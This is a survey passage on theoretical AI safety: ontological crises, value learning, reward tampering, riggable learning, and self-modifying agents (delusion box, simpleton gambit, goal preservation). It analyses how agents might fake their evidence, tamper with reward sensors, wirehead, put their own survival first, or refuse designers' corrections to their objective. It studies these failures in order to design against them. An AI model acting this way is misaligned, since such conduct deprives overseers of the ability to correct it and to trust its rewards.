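Sometimes the designers understand the agent's first model and can write a utility function for it, but the agent then learns a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose an agent's utility depends on the temperature of a room, and its model uses classical physics to define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as definite objects, in which case the utility function no longer refers to anything.

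A reward maximizer has no such crisis, because its possible observations stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc finds reward maximization unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and reward is only a proxy for them.

His own method translates states of the new model into states of the old one. Both models have finitely many hidden states and the same actions and observations. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ holds the probability of each observation in each state. A translation $\phi$ assigns every new state a probability distribution over old states, and the utility of a new state is the corresponding average:

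$$u_1(s_1) = \sum_{s_0} \phi(s_0 \mid s_1)\,u_0(s_0).$$

To choose $\phi$, we also need a translation $\psi$ from old states to new ones. The aim is for each model to be able to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply the old model's rules for an action and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. Writing $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of two matrices, the method minimizes

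$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

(The observation terms here follow de Blanc's explanation. The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each.)

De Blanc tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of a simple search, with a second goal added for comparison.

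| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal is old square 4 | Utility if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it would go to the second square and count the middle one as half a success.

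The search found different solutions depending on where it started, and the best one loses some information. If we translate the middle square into the old model and back, we return to the middle square only 28% of the time. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, changes to the agent's sensors, or models with time steps of different lengths.

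A deeper limitation is that the method matches states by how they behave, which may not be what makes them valuable. Suppose an old model has a single state for "patient lying still", with a utility of 1, and the new model distinguishes sleep from a coma. The old state is probably the closest match for both, so both get a utility of 1. The designers would have given them different utilities if they had known the new model would separate them.

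De Blanc suggests that before turning the agent on, designers could translate its utility function into every model it might adopt. The agent could then keep all its programs, which avoids the problems with refitting a single model. But a universal agent considers infinitely many programs, and most of them are nothing like a model of a small corridor.

### Learning among candidate utility functions

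Designers who don't know the right utility function could also have the agent learn it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed such agents, called value learners, as an alternative to reward maximizers. He argued that in the real world, reward can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward. People don't have that goal, so a very intelligent agent that does will often work against them. As Hibbard summarizes the argument, such an agent will alter its environment to get rewards whether or not this achieves what its designers intended.

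A value learner has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule $L(u \mid h)$, which gives the probability that $u$ is the right one after history $h$. It chooses the action

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{h_m} \rho(h_m \mid ha) \sum_u L(u \mid h_m)\,u(h_m),$$

where $h_m$ ranges over the complete histories that could follow, assuming that the agent also chooses its later actions well. The agent scores each complete history with the utility functions that this same history supports.

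AIXI also begins with uncertainty about what brings reward, and Genewein and colleagues describe it as considering every computable reward function. But AIXI is designed only to predict and increase the rewards it receives, whereas a value learner tries to maximize the unknown function itself. Rewards matter to a value learner only if $L$ treats them as evidence about that function.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the formula with a drone that delivers sandwiches. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the customer wants cheese and a 40% chance that they want ham. Bringing the right sandwich has a utility of 1, bringing the wrong one has a utility of 0, and calling the customer reduces utility by 0.1. Without calling, the drone should bring cheese, for an expected utility of 0.6. If it calls first, it can always bring the right sandwich, for a utility of 0.9.

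The drone sees this benefit only because it judges each delivery by what it will believe after the call. If it used its present beliefs, it would value cheese at 0.6 and ham at 0.4 whatever the customer answered, so it would never call. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends this kind of argument about the value of information to agents that refine their own values.

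### What counts as evidence about utility

Dewey's agents can learn any utility function if the designers specify what counts as evidence about it, but specifying this is most of the work. An agent can refute a hypothesis about the world by checking its predictions against observations, but the hypothesis that cheese is better than ham predicts nothing until someone adds an assumption about how people who prefer cheese behave.

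The agent can't learn this assumption from experience, because it never observes the correct utility function alongside the evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* therefore concludes that the designers must supply it. One proposal is to assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, so that the agent can infer their goals from their actions. But the rationality assumption doesn't apply to evidence that the agent has corrupted.

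Labelled examples raise a different difficulty, since many utility functions can fit the same labels. If everyone labelled "happy" is smiling, a function that counts smiles fits the examples perfectly. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* examines open problems in learning from labelled data, and Everitt and Hutter list such unforeseen generalizations among the issues their own proposal does not yet address.

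Even a reasonable rule can give the agent an incentive to fake its evidence. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that ordinary wireheading is impossible for these agents because the utility function changes through an abstract rule, which no physical action can alter. The agent indeed can't alter $L$, but its actions affect the history to which it applies $L$. Suppose the drone has only ham sandwiches left, and $L$ accepts any voice on the line as the customer's. Delivering ham is worth 0.4, but it is worth 1 if the drone first plays itself a recording of someone asking for ham.

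### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter use reward to fill the gap in Dewey's proposal. As in their chess example, a judge issues an inner reward $\check r$ and the agent receives $r = d_s(\check r)$, where $d_s$ is the self-delusion function. The inner reward is the true utility of the state, $\check r = u^*(s)$, but the agent doesn't know the function $u^*$. When the sensors work, $r = u^*(s)$, so the reward is excellent evidence about $u^*$. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent uses rewards only as evidence about $u^*$.

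The agent starts with a prior $C(u)$ over candidate utility functions. When it receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every candidate with $u(s) \neq r$ and rescales the weights of the others to get $C(u \mid s, r)$. It also has ordinary predictions about what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ for the state that an action leads to and $B(r \mid s)$ for the reward it will receive there, including any effect of tampering. Once it has received $r$ in state $s$, the agent judges that state by the weighted average of the surviving candidates:

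$$\bar u(s,r) = \sum_u u(s)\,C(u \mid s,r).$$

For an agent that acts once, the value of an action is the average of this number over the states and rewards that might follow:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,\bar u(s,r).$$

This agent still wireheads. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it can set its reward sensor however it likes. It considers two utility functions:

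| Candidate | Prior | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The neutral position has a utility of 0 under both candidates. But if the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, it becomes certain of $u_2$, because only $u_2$ gives a lost game a utility of 1. This is the highest utility possible under $u_2$, so the plan has a value of 1. The agent chooses it, although it initially thought that losing was probably bad.

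The same thing happens in general. After the agent receives a reward $r$ in state $s$, every surviving candidate gives that state a utility of exactly $r$. So $\bar u(s,r)$ is just $r$, and the value of an action is its expected reward:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,r.$$

A value learner that trusts its rewards in this way is a reward maximizer, despite the different motivation behind its design.

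### Restricting the agent's actions

The agent's two sets of beliefs disagree about the faked reward. Going by the candidates and their weights, a lost game should produce a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. Going by its predictions, the agent is certain to receive a 1, because it has fixed the sensor. Everitt and Hutter let the agent take an action only if there is no such disagreement, meaning that

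$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to. Here $C(r \mid s)$ is the total prior weight of the candidates that give $s$ a utility of $r$.

Losing with a fixed sensor fails this test. Losing with an honest sensor passes it but has a value of $\tfrac23(-1) + \tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The general proof is short. For any action that passes the test, we can replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$ and average the agent's later beliefs over the rewards it might receive:

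$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s,r) = C(u).$$

The average is the belief it began with. Substituting this in the formula for $V(a)$ gives

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula for the agent's value. Among the permitted actions, the agent can raise that value only by bringing about states that are better according to its present beliefs about utility.

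Everitt and Hutter's condition applies the law of conservation of expected evidence to utility functions instead of facts. They adapted it from *Motivated Value Selection*, in which Armstrong (2015) looked for conditions under which an agent wouldn't manipulate the process that gives it its values. Armstrong found that the problem is fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warned that this may be too restrictive. Everitt and Hutter compare their condition to looking for milk in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is any, but seeing milk should.

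The four-action room needs a small adjustment to fit this scheme. Suppose that the even odds of a pay signal after WORK reflect doubt about whether the judge values a finished job at 1 or 0, and that an unfinished job is worth 0 either way. WORK then passes the test and is worth 0.5. BOX fails if the agent requests a pay signal of 1, because neither candidate would give that reward for an unfinished job. TEST, NOISE and the remaining versions of BOX pass but are worth 0, so the agent chooses WORK.

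If an agent maximizes the last formula directly, with no restriction on its actions, and $C$ stays fixed, it never learns from its rewards. If the designers instead update $C$ after each reward, the agent's objective changes somewhat at every step, which gives it a reason to prevent the next update. The restricted agent has no such reason because it plans with the beliefs it will have later.

### What the restriction assumes

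The scheme's main attraction is that designers only need to compare two probability distributions. They don't need a list of tampering actions, or a way to tell from the agent's memory whether it has altered a sensor. But the two distributions must agree in every state where nobody has tampered, or the agent will reject honest actions too.

Everitt and Hutter suggest working out $C$ from $B$, using a few states that the designers know to be free of tampering. In each such state, the predicted probability of a reward must equal the total weight of the candidates that would give it, so each possible reward gives one equation. With enough equations, one can solve for the weights. Two well-chosen states provided enough equations in their experiment, which had ten candidates and seven possible rewards.

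The agent in that experiment could choose among 20 states, which combined five conditions of the world with four sensor settings: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. A reward maximizer always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. In most versions of the experiment, only states with an accurate sensor passed the restricted agent's test.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences open, along with what happens when $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. The theorem also removes the incentive to tamper without ruling out tampering itself. In the neutral chess position, for example, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the agent may set its sensor to report 0 permanently. Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't, because tampering takes deliberate effort and gains it nothing. (They write that this setting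 would also pass in the lost game. By their own definition it fails there, since neither candidate gives a lost game a utility of 0.)

The choice of candidate utility functions matters too. One candidate might be "whatever the sensor reports", which is the proximal model from Cohen's argument in another form. It fits every reward the agent could receive, tampered or not, and it directly favors tampering. Everitt and Hutter hope that such candidates would have little prior weight. They also suggest utility functions that add up contributions from many small parts of the world, so that the state of one sensor could make only a small difference.

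### Rigged learning

For agents that learn their objective over many steps while pursuing it, Armstrong and colleagues give the most general analysis of manipulation. Their agents use Dewey's formula, and they call $L$ the learning process. It is uninfluenceable if each possible world $\mu$ determines the probability that a utility function is right, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which world it is in:

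$$L(u \mid h_m) = \sum_\mu P(u \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_m).$$

It is unriggable if the agent can't change the average of the utility functions it might end up with, so that

$$\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid \pi) \sum_u L(u \mid h_m)\,u$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and remains so after any partial history. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, by the law of conservation of expected evidence.

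These properties need not hold together for the child who adopts one parent's answer about whether to become a banker (worth 10) or a doctor (worth 1). Whether the child can manipulate the outcome depends on what it believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
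| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

With independent answers, the child can't expect to gain by choosing one parent over the other. But in one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, the right career in that world would not depend on which parent the child asked. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, and since this world is still possible after her answer, banking must be right in it. The same reasoning about the father's answer shows that medicine must be right in it. Both can't be right, so the child's choice of parent affects what it learns.

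In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) showed that this framework closely matches the causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. In a comment there, Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with medical trials. If a drug helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, its average effect is zero even though it affects every patient. An unriggable process similarly allows the agent's choices to have effects in individual worlds as long as they average to zero, while an uninfluenceable process allows no effect in any world.

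Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a large enough set of worlds, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour. But the counterpart's utility functions can be strange. In the example with independent answers, when both parents would say "doctor", the child's utility function is $\tfrac32$ times the doctor's reward minus $\tfrac12$ times the banker's. So the theorem doesn't mean that every unriggable process learns what its designers intended.

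A riggable process can make an agent do worse by every utility function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both careers. The child still asks the mother, because becoming a banker is worth 10 − 1 = 9 after the penalty, while asking the father would lead to a career worth only 1. Yet asking the father would have given a higher score both as a banker and as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. An agent with a riggable process may also avoid it, but there is always some relabelling of its utility functions that would lead it to make one.

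### Using answers that the agent can't affect

Armstrong and colleagues make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn from what *would* have happened under a fixed default policy. In their example, we ask an agent to maximize the reward function that we wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago, and it can't influence what the envelope contains. If we ask it to maximize whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. We could instead ask it to maximize what we would have written in an hour if we had never turned it on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what we would have written.

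This was tested in a small gridworld. An agent starts next to some money, which is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, which is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step away and the mother two, in opposite directions, and every move costs 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its learning process gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so its right career is whatever she would say. In the table, the standard agent is also scored by her answer.

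| The agent's belief | What the standard agent does | Its expected score by its own lights | Its score by the mother's answer | The counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
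| Both agree, answer unknown | asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it still goes to ask her, because only an actual answer changes its objective. When it knows that both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them, because it can count half of the banker's reward until it asks. In both cases, the counterfactual agent acts on what it already knows. When the answers are independent, the standard agent asks the father only because he is closer.

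The comparison depends on the designers' choice to treat the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had been to ask the father, the standard agent would have done better with independent answers. A counterfactual agent also has to predict events that never happen. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it can learn to do this if the causes are stable and the same in the real and hypothetical cases, but that it may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. An agent with uninfluenceable learning may still interrogate people by force to get more information about its objective.

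Hibbard thinks that people can't write down their values accurately, but that a machine might learn them statistically, much as translation software does better by learning from examples than by following linguists' rules. In this version of his two-agent design, the observing agent's model includes each person. The second agent uses the model to show possible futures to the simulated people, who rate them from 0 to 1. It then maximizes an average of the ratings, adjusted so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one.

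Hibbard uses the ratings of people as they were when the second agent started. If their future selves did the rating, the agent would have a reason to change them. For example, it might drug everyone into contentment if people would rate that future 1 once they were in it, even though they would rate it 0.1 today. Hibbard also fixes the list of people at the start, so that the agent can't gain by creating new people who are easy to please. Because the ratings are fixed, the agent ignores real changes in what people value. Hibbard considers updating them periodically but acknowledges that this could bring new risks, and he has no proof that the agent avoids all unintended behaviour.

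Armstrong and colleagues describe the same trade-off. If people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designers must decide much in advance, including what the evidence means. If the agent is to learn its objective by asking a parent, someone must first define "asking" and "parent", and the agent must match those definitions to its model.

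## Agents whose code can be changed

Whatever objective the designers choose, they have to write it into a program. On a real machine, the agent, other people or a hardware fault might change that program. The delusion box leaves this out, because it changes only the agent's observations. In their first 2011 paper, Orseau and Ring studied agents that can rewrite themselves in a world that can read their code. In the second, they let the world rewrite the code too.

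### A program and its executor

A universal agent needs infinite computation but has a short definition, so Orseau and Ring separate the definition from its execution. The definition is a program $c$, perhaps tens of kilobytes long, that exists in the real world. An imaginary executor runs $c$ instantly, however much computation it needs, and nothing can alter the executor.

At each step, the executor runs the current program on the history and gets two outputs, an action $a$ and the program $c$ that it will run at the next step. An agent that outputs its present program again stays as it is. The initial program chooses the pair with the highest value:

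$$v_t(h,\langle a,c\rangle)=\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,\Big[w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big],\qquad h'=hao.$$

The earlier recursion assumed that the agent would always take the best action later. Here, $c(h')$ is whatever the new program would do after the history $h'$, but the agent scores the result with its current $u$, $w$ and $\rho$. If a chess agent considers turning into a program that tries to lose, it expects losses and scores them as losses, even though the new program would score them as wins.

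Orseau and Ring argue that an agent may never need to change its code as long as nothing else has access to it. Another program could help only by taking better actions, and the present program can compute those actions and take them itself.

### The simpleton gambit

That argument fails if the world can read the code, because the world may then treat two agents differently even though they act alike. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the simpleton gambit, in which a famous scientist whom you trust completely offers you an operation. It will make you happy, all-knowing or immortal forever, whichever you choose, but also as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that it will go wrong. For an artificial agent, accepting means replacing its program with one that always outputs action 0 and a copy of itself.

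The agent can't get the reward by imitating a simpleton. It could keep its own program and output action 0 forever, but an environment that reads the program can withhold the reward from any agent that isn't actually a simpleton.

Each agent needs a different offer, because each has a different utility function.

| Agent | What it gets as a simpleton | Informed agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
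| Reward maximizer | a reward of 1 forever | accepts | accepts once it is confident enough |
| Goal seeker | a goal it can't reach otherwise | accepts | accepts after other ways have failed |
| Prediction seeker | observations that are easy to predict | accepts | unclear |
| Knowledge seeker | complex observations instead of very simple ones | accepts | accepts once it has little else to learn |
| Survival agent | no consistent offer exists | refuses | refuses |

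The reward maximizer's calculation and thresholds are the same as for the delusion box, except that $p$ is now the probability that the offer is genuine. An agent can try a delusion box for a step or two to raise its confidence, but it can't try being a simpleton, because a simpleton never changes back. It needs other evidence, such as seeing what happened to other machines.

The learning prediction seeker is the doubtful case because it has little to gain. Its total number of mistakes is limited however long it lives. It must also understand its world well to be confident that the offer is genuine, and by then it may already predict well.

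The knowledge seeker starts by learning what it can with its own program. Eventually, this can delete only a tiny amount of the remaining weight, while the observations promised to the simpleton would delete more, so the agent accepts the offer. It will give up its intelligence because its utility $-\rho(h)$ depends only on the history. This utility rises when the observations would rule out many programs, even if the agent can no longer draw conclusions from them. The information-seeking agent's utility also depends only on the history, so it would accept a similar offer if the promised observations were informative and not just random.

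A model-based utility function doesn't prevent this either. If a surgeon would cure John Smith only in exchange for the agent's intelligence, an agent whose utility is John Smith's health would agree. The exception is the survival agent, whose utility Orseau and Ring define as 1 while its code is the original code and 0 otherwise, so nobody can offer it full utility in exchange for changing its code.

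Orseau and Ring also found that self-modification makes the usual test of a learning agent unreliable. The test compares the agent's actions with those of the informed agent after the same history. If the learning agent becomes a simpleton at the first step, the informed agent must become one too in order to share its history. Both then output action 0 forever, so the learning agent passes the test perfectly. Orseau and Ring found no replacement without its own problems, so they informally compare the agent with one that hasn't changed its code. By that standard, no reward maximizer is optimal in every world. One that always refuses the gambit does worse where the offer is genuine, and for one that ever accepts, there is a world where the offer was a trick and it gets no reward from then on.

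Milder offers may be more realistic. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might change its utility function to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. This works only if other agents can at least partly observe the utility function. Suppose an agent can earn 5 alone. A trading partner would give it 8 now if it paid back 2 later, but the partner can read its code and sees that it would keep the 2, so it refuses. If the agent rewrites itself to value paying its debts, it gets the deal and ends up with 6, so the change is worth making by its original utility function.

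### A world that can rewrite the agent

In Ring and Orseau's second paper, the agent's action consists of a program for the delusion box, an action for the inner environment, and the code the agent asks to run next. The inner environment returns an observation and the code that the executor will actually run, which may differ from what the agent asked for. The agent is now mortal, in the sense that the inner environment can replace its program with one that no longer pursues its objective.

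The survival agent uses the same flat window as the reward maximizer, so it tries to keep its original code for as many of the coming steps as it can. Knowing its surroundings helps it avoid danger, but Ring and Orseau state (Statement 5) that it will stop exploring in some environments. They describe a world with two actions, where action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step before the world restores it.

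The deletion works like a negative reward, so the argument that AIXI stops exploring applies here too. If the agent looks 500 steps ahead, it loses one step of utility by taking action 0 and can save at most about 500, so the action isn't worth trying once the chance of any benefit falls below about one in 500. After that, the agent gets no more evidence about action 0, so it won't find out if the action later starts to open a shelter it is going to need.

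### The reward maximizer as a survival agent

Statement 6 is that an informed reward maximizer with a delusion box is equivalent to the informed survival agent under two conditions:

1. The agent's program is always either the original or one particular simpleton, which sets the delusion box to output 0 at every step.
2. The rest of the observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent loses no information by faking its reward.

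The two agents have the same horizon function. To prove the agents equivalent, Ring and Orseau also need to show that both agents have the same utility at every step, meaning that the reward is 1 exactly when the program is the original.

If the program is the original, the reward is 1, because the optimal reward maximizer sets the box to output 1, and any lower reward would be suboptimal. Conversely, if the reward is 1, the program must be the original, because the only alternative is the simpleton, which sets the box to output 0.

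Because the agent fakes only its reward, it can still see threats to its code and act against them. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly and to become identical in the limit, but they don't prove this.

A reward maximizer protects its code only as long as its reward depends on that code. A reward of 1 implies an intact program only if a replacement would earn less. In the simpleton gambit, the replacement earns 1 forever, so a reward maximizer accepts a change that a survival agent refuses. The equivalence between a reward of 1 and an intact program also requires that the box need a new program at every step. If the box kept running the last program it received, the reward would stay at 1 after the agent's code was gone, and the agent would have no reason to protect the code.

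### Staying blind or staying safe

In Ring and Orseau's special case for the prediction seeker, the simpleton leaves the box open, so real observations come through. The prediction seeker can feed itself a predictable sequence forever as long as it keeps its program, but if it loses its program, it faces a complicated world that it predicts badly for a long time. The informed version therefore behaves much like a survival agent.

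But unlike a reward maximizer, the prediction seeker has to cover all of its observations, which include any sign of danger. To live longer, it must look at the world, and looking brings prediction errors. Suppose it has 100 steps left in its window and would predict real observations correctly half the time. There is a probability $p$ that something will replace its program after this step unless it looks and gets out of the way. Looking for one step costs it 0.5 correct predictions on average. Losing its program costs it half of the next 99, or 49.5. It should therefore look only if

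$$49.5\,p > 0.5,$$

which means that $p$ is above about 1%. While its observations are covered, it also gets no evidence that $p$ has risen. Ring and Orseau call this a cruel dilemma and think that the learning agent may find the box quite appealing anyway.

The goal seeker's behavior depends on its goal. It may first find a safe state in the inner environment, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. Or it may pursue the goal honestly, unless that is more dangerous than using the box. It gets utility only once, so it has less reason than the other agents to protect itself. The robot that needs three images of a full cup, for example, has to stay intact only until it has seen them.

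### The knowledge seeker's reason to survive

Statement 7 is that the informed knowledge seeker doesn't reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simpler relative, a surprise seeker, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from what it predicted. They assume that an agent whose program has changed sees only a predictable 0. A surprised agent must then still have its original program. But an agent with its original program isn't always surprised, so the equivalence fails in that direction. (The arrows in the paper's argument point the opposite way, but the reasons are these.)

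The reward maximizer passes the same test only because the box gives it full utility whenever it is intact. No box can give full utility to an agent that wants to be surprised by its world or learn about it. The knowledge seeker still avoids threats to its program because it needs intelligence to choose good experiments, and Ring and Orseau say that the danger makes it somewhat more timid. Once it is safe, it goes back to investigating its surroundings, whereas a survival agent would only keep itself safe.

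### Hibbard's proof that agents keep their objectives

An agent might also change its objective without outside pressure. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued informally that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. Hibbard needed a result like this for his proposal, because a model-based utility function is of little use if the agent can replace it with one that makes the delusion box attractive.

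In his formal version, a policy $\pi$ takes a history and returns both an action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ to follow next. Its value is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_o\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao),$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed discount between 0 and 1. The agent's own policy, $\pi^*$, always chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard's Proposition 4 says that $\pi^*$ will always choose itself as the next policy, given three assumptions:

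1. The discount $\gamma$ is constant.
2. The environment can't read or write the agent's program.
3. The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, $\pi^*$ switches to another policy $\pi'$. By the third assumption, $\pi'$ must have a strictly higher value. Both values are averages over the next observation, with the same probabilities, so after some observation $\pi'$ must be worth more than $\pi^*$. Both values then contain the same utility $u$ and the same discount $\gamma$, which cancel, so $\pi'$ must choose a more valuable action and successor than $\pi^*$ does. But $\pi^*$ by definition chooses the most valuable pair, so this is impossible.

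Without the second assumption, the simpleton gambit is a counterexample. The example of the envelope that gains one more digit at every step, which Hibbard doesn't discuss, shows that the first assumption matters too. If a knowledge seeker with a moving horizon foresees that it will keep waiting, it can do better by turning into a program that opens the envelope on a fixed date. An agent with a moving horizon may therefore have a good reason to rewrite itself even when nobody else can see its code.

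Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions despite Proposition 4, because the framework already includes updating its model by looking back at its history. He says the agent can't recognize a better model by looking forward, since it would have to judge the new model using the old one's forecasts.

Nothing in the proof depends on utility coming from a model. It applies equally to an agent that maximizes reward.

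### Three ways to value a change

Proposition 4 is about an agent that already evaluates self-modification sensibly. Its designers could easily build one that doesn't, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show. In their model, the agent can adopt any available policy or utility function at any step. They judge its performance by the utility function it started with, $u_1$, and distinguish three ways in which it might evaluate its future:

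- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its current utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self would act.

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent send a command that changes its utility function to always return 1.

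Suppose each game is one step and the agent discounts each step by 0.9, so that a reward of 1 in every game is worth 10 in total. The agent averages a reward of 0.6 per game when it tries to win. After the change, every move would have the same utility, so suppose it would play carelessly and average 0.1. It can send the command without disturbing the current game. The last column shows another option, which is to hack the chess program so that it always reports a reward of 1.

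| Agent | Leave everything alone | Change the utility function | Hack the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, after any history, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to change its utility function to one that always returns 1. Its behavior after that is less certain. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its high utility and could be hard to stop. In a more harmless case, it doesn't mind being shut down.

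The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it expects to play equally well with either utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that its value doesn't depend on which modifications it makes, so it may damage itself by accident. They give the example of a Mars rover that breaks its computer by running into a rock. An ignorant rover might correctly predict the collision and the damage, yet still assume that it would keep driving and taking measurements as before.

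The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.1 from each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so it ignores the bug. Hibbard's self-modifying agents and those of Orseau and Ring are also realistic. Of the three kinds, only the realistic agent is guaranteed to perform well as measured by $u_1$.

By Proposition 4, a policy that never modifies itself can be optimal. Everitt and colleagues go further in their theorem about realistic agents, proving that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by $u_1$ in the situations it actually reaches. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, or break ties in any way. The proof relies on the agent giving every possible observation some probability. A new policy that would act badly after even one of these observations would therefore lower the agent's expected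 utility, so an optimal agent wouldn't choose it. The new policy may contain mistakes only for situations that can no longer arise.

This theorem also assumes that observations don't depend on the agent's modifications, which rules out a world that responds to the agent's code. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the result that agents accept the simpleton gambit. A realistic agent in Orseau and Ring's setting would correctly predict that accepting would make it a simpleton, and would accept because its current utility function favours the outcome.

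### Faking the reward with the objective intact

In the last column of the table, all three agents gain from hacking the reward. The chess agent's utility function is "the reward I receive", and the hack raises the function's input without changing the function. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from their theorem, and Proposition 4 doesn't cover it either. Both results are about whether an agent will replace $u$, which a reward maximizer doesn't need to do to get the highest possible utility.

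Keeping its objective can make such an agent harder to fix. Suppose the four-action room lets agents act repeatedly, and the designers offer to edit the reward maximizer so that it values the finished job. A realistic reward maximizer would refuse, because it collects a reward of 1 per step from BOX, while its edited successor would choose WORK and collect an average of 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues describe this resistance to correction as a general drawback of realistic agents. If designers make a mistake in $u_1$, the agent will protect the mistake. They add that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns about people's values may rewrite itself to stop learning. An agent with a rule for random exploration may likewise delete the rule, since exploring at random usually lowers its expected utility.

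### Without an outside executor

All of these results assume the agent can foresee exactly what any new program would do. Orseau and Ring's executor provides this ability, but a real machine can't have it and may have to trust a successor without being able to calculate its every decision in advance. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that uses formal logic to reason about its future versions. They found that a naively designed agent can reason incorrectly and so put off an important task forever.

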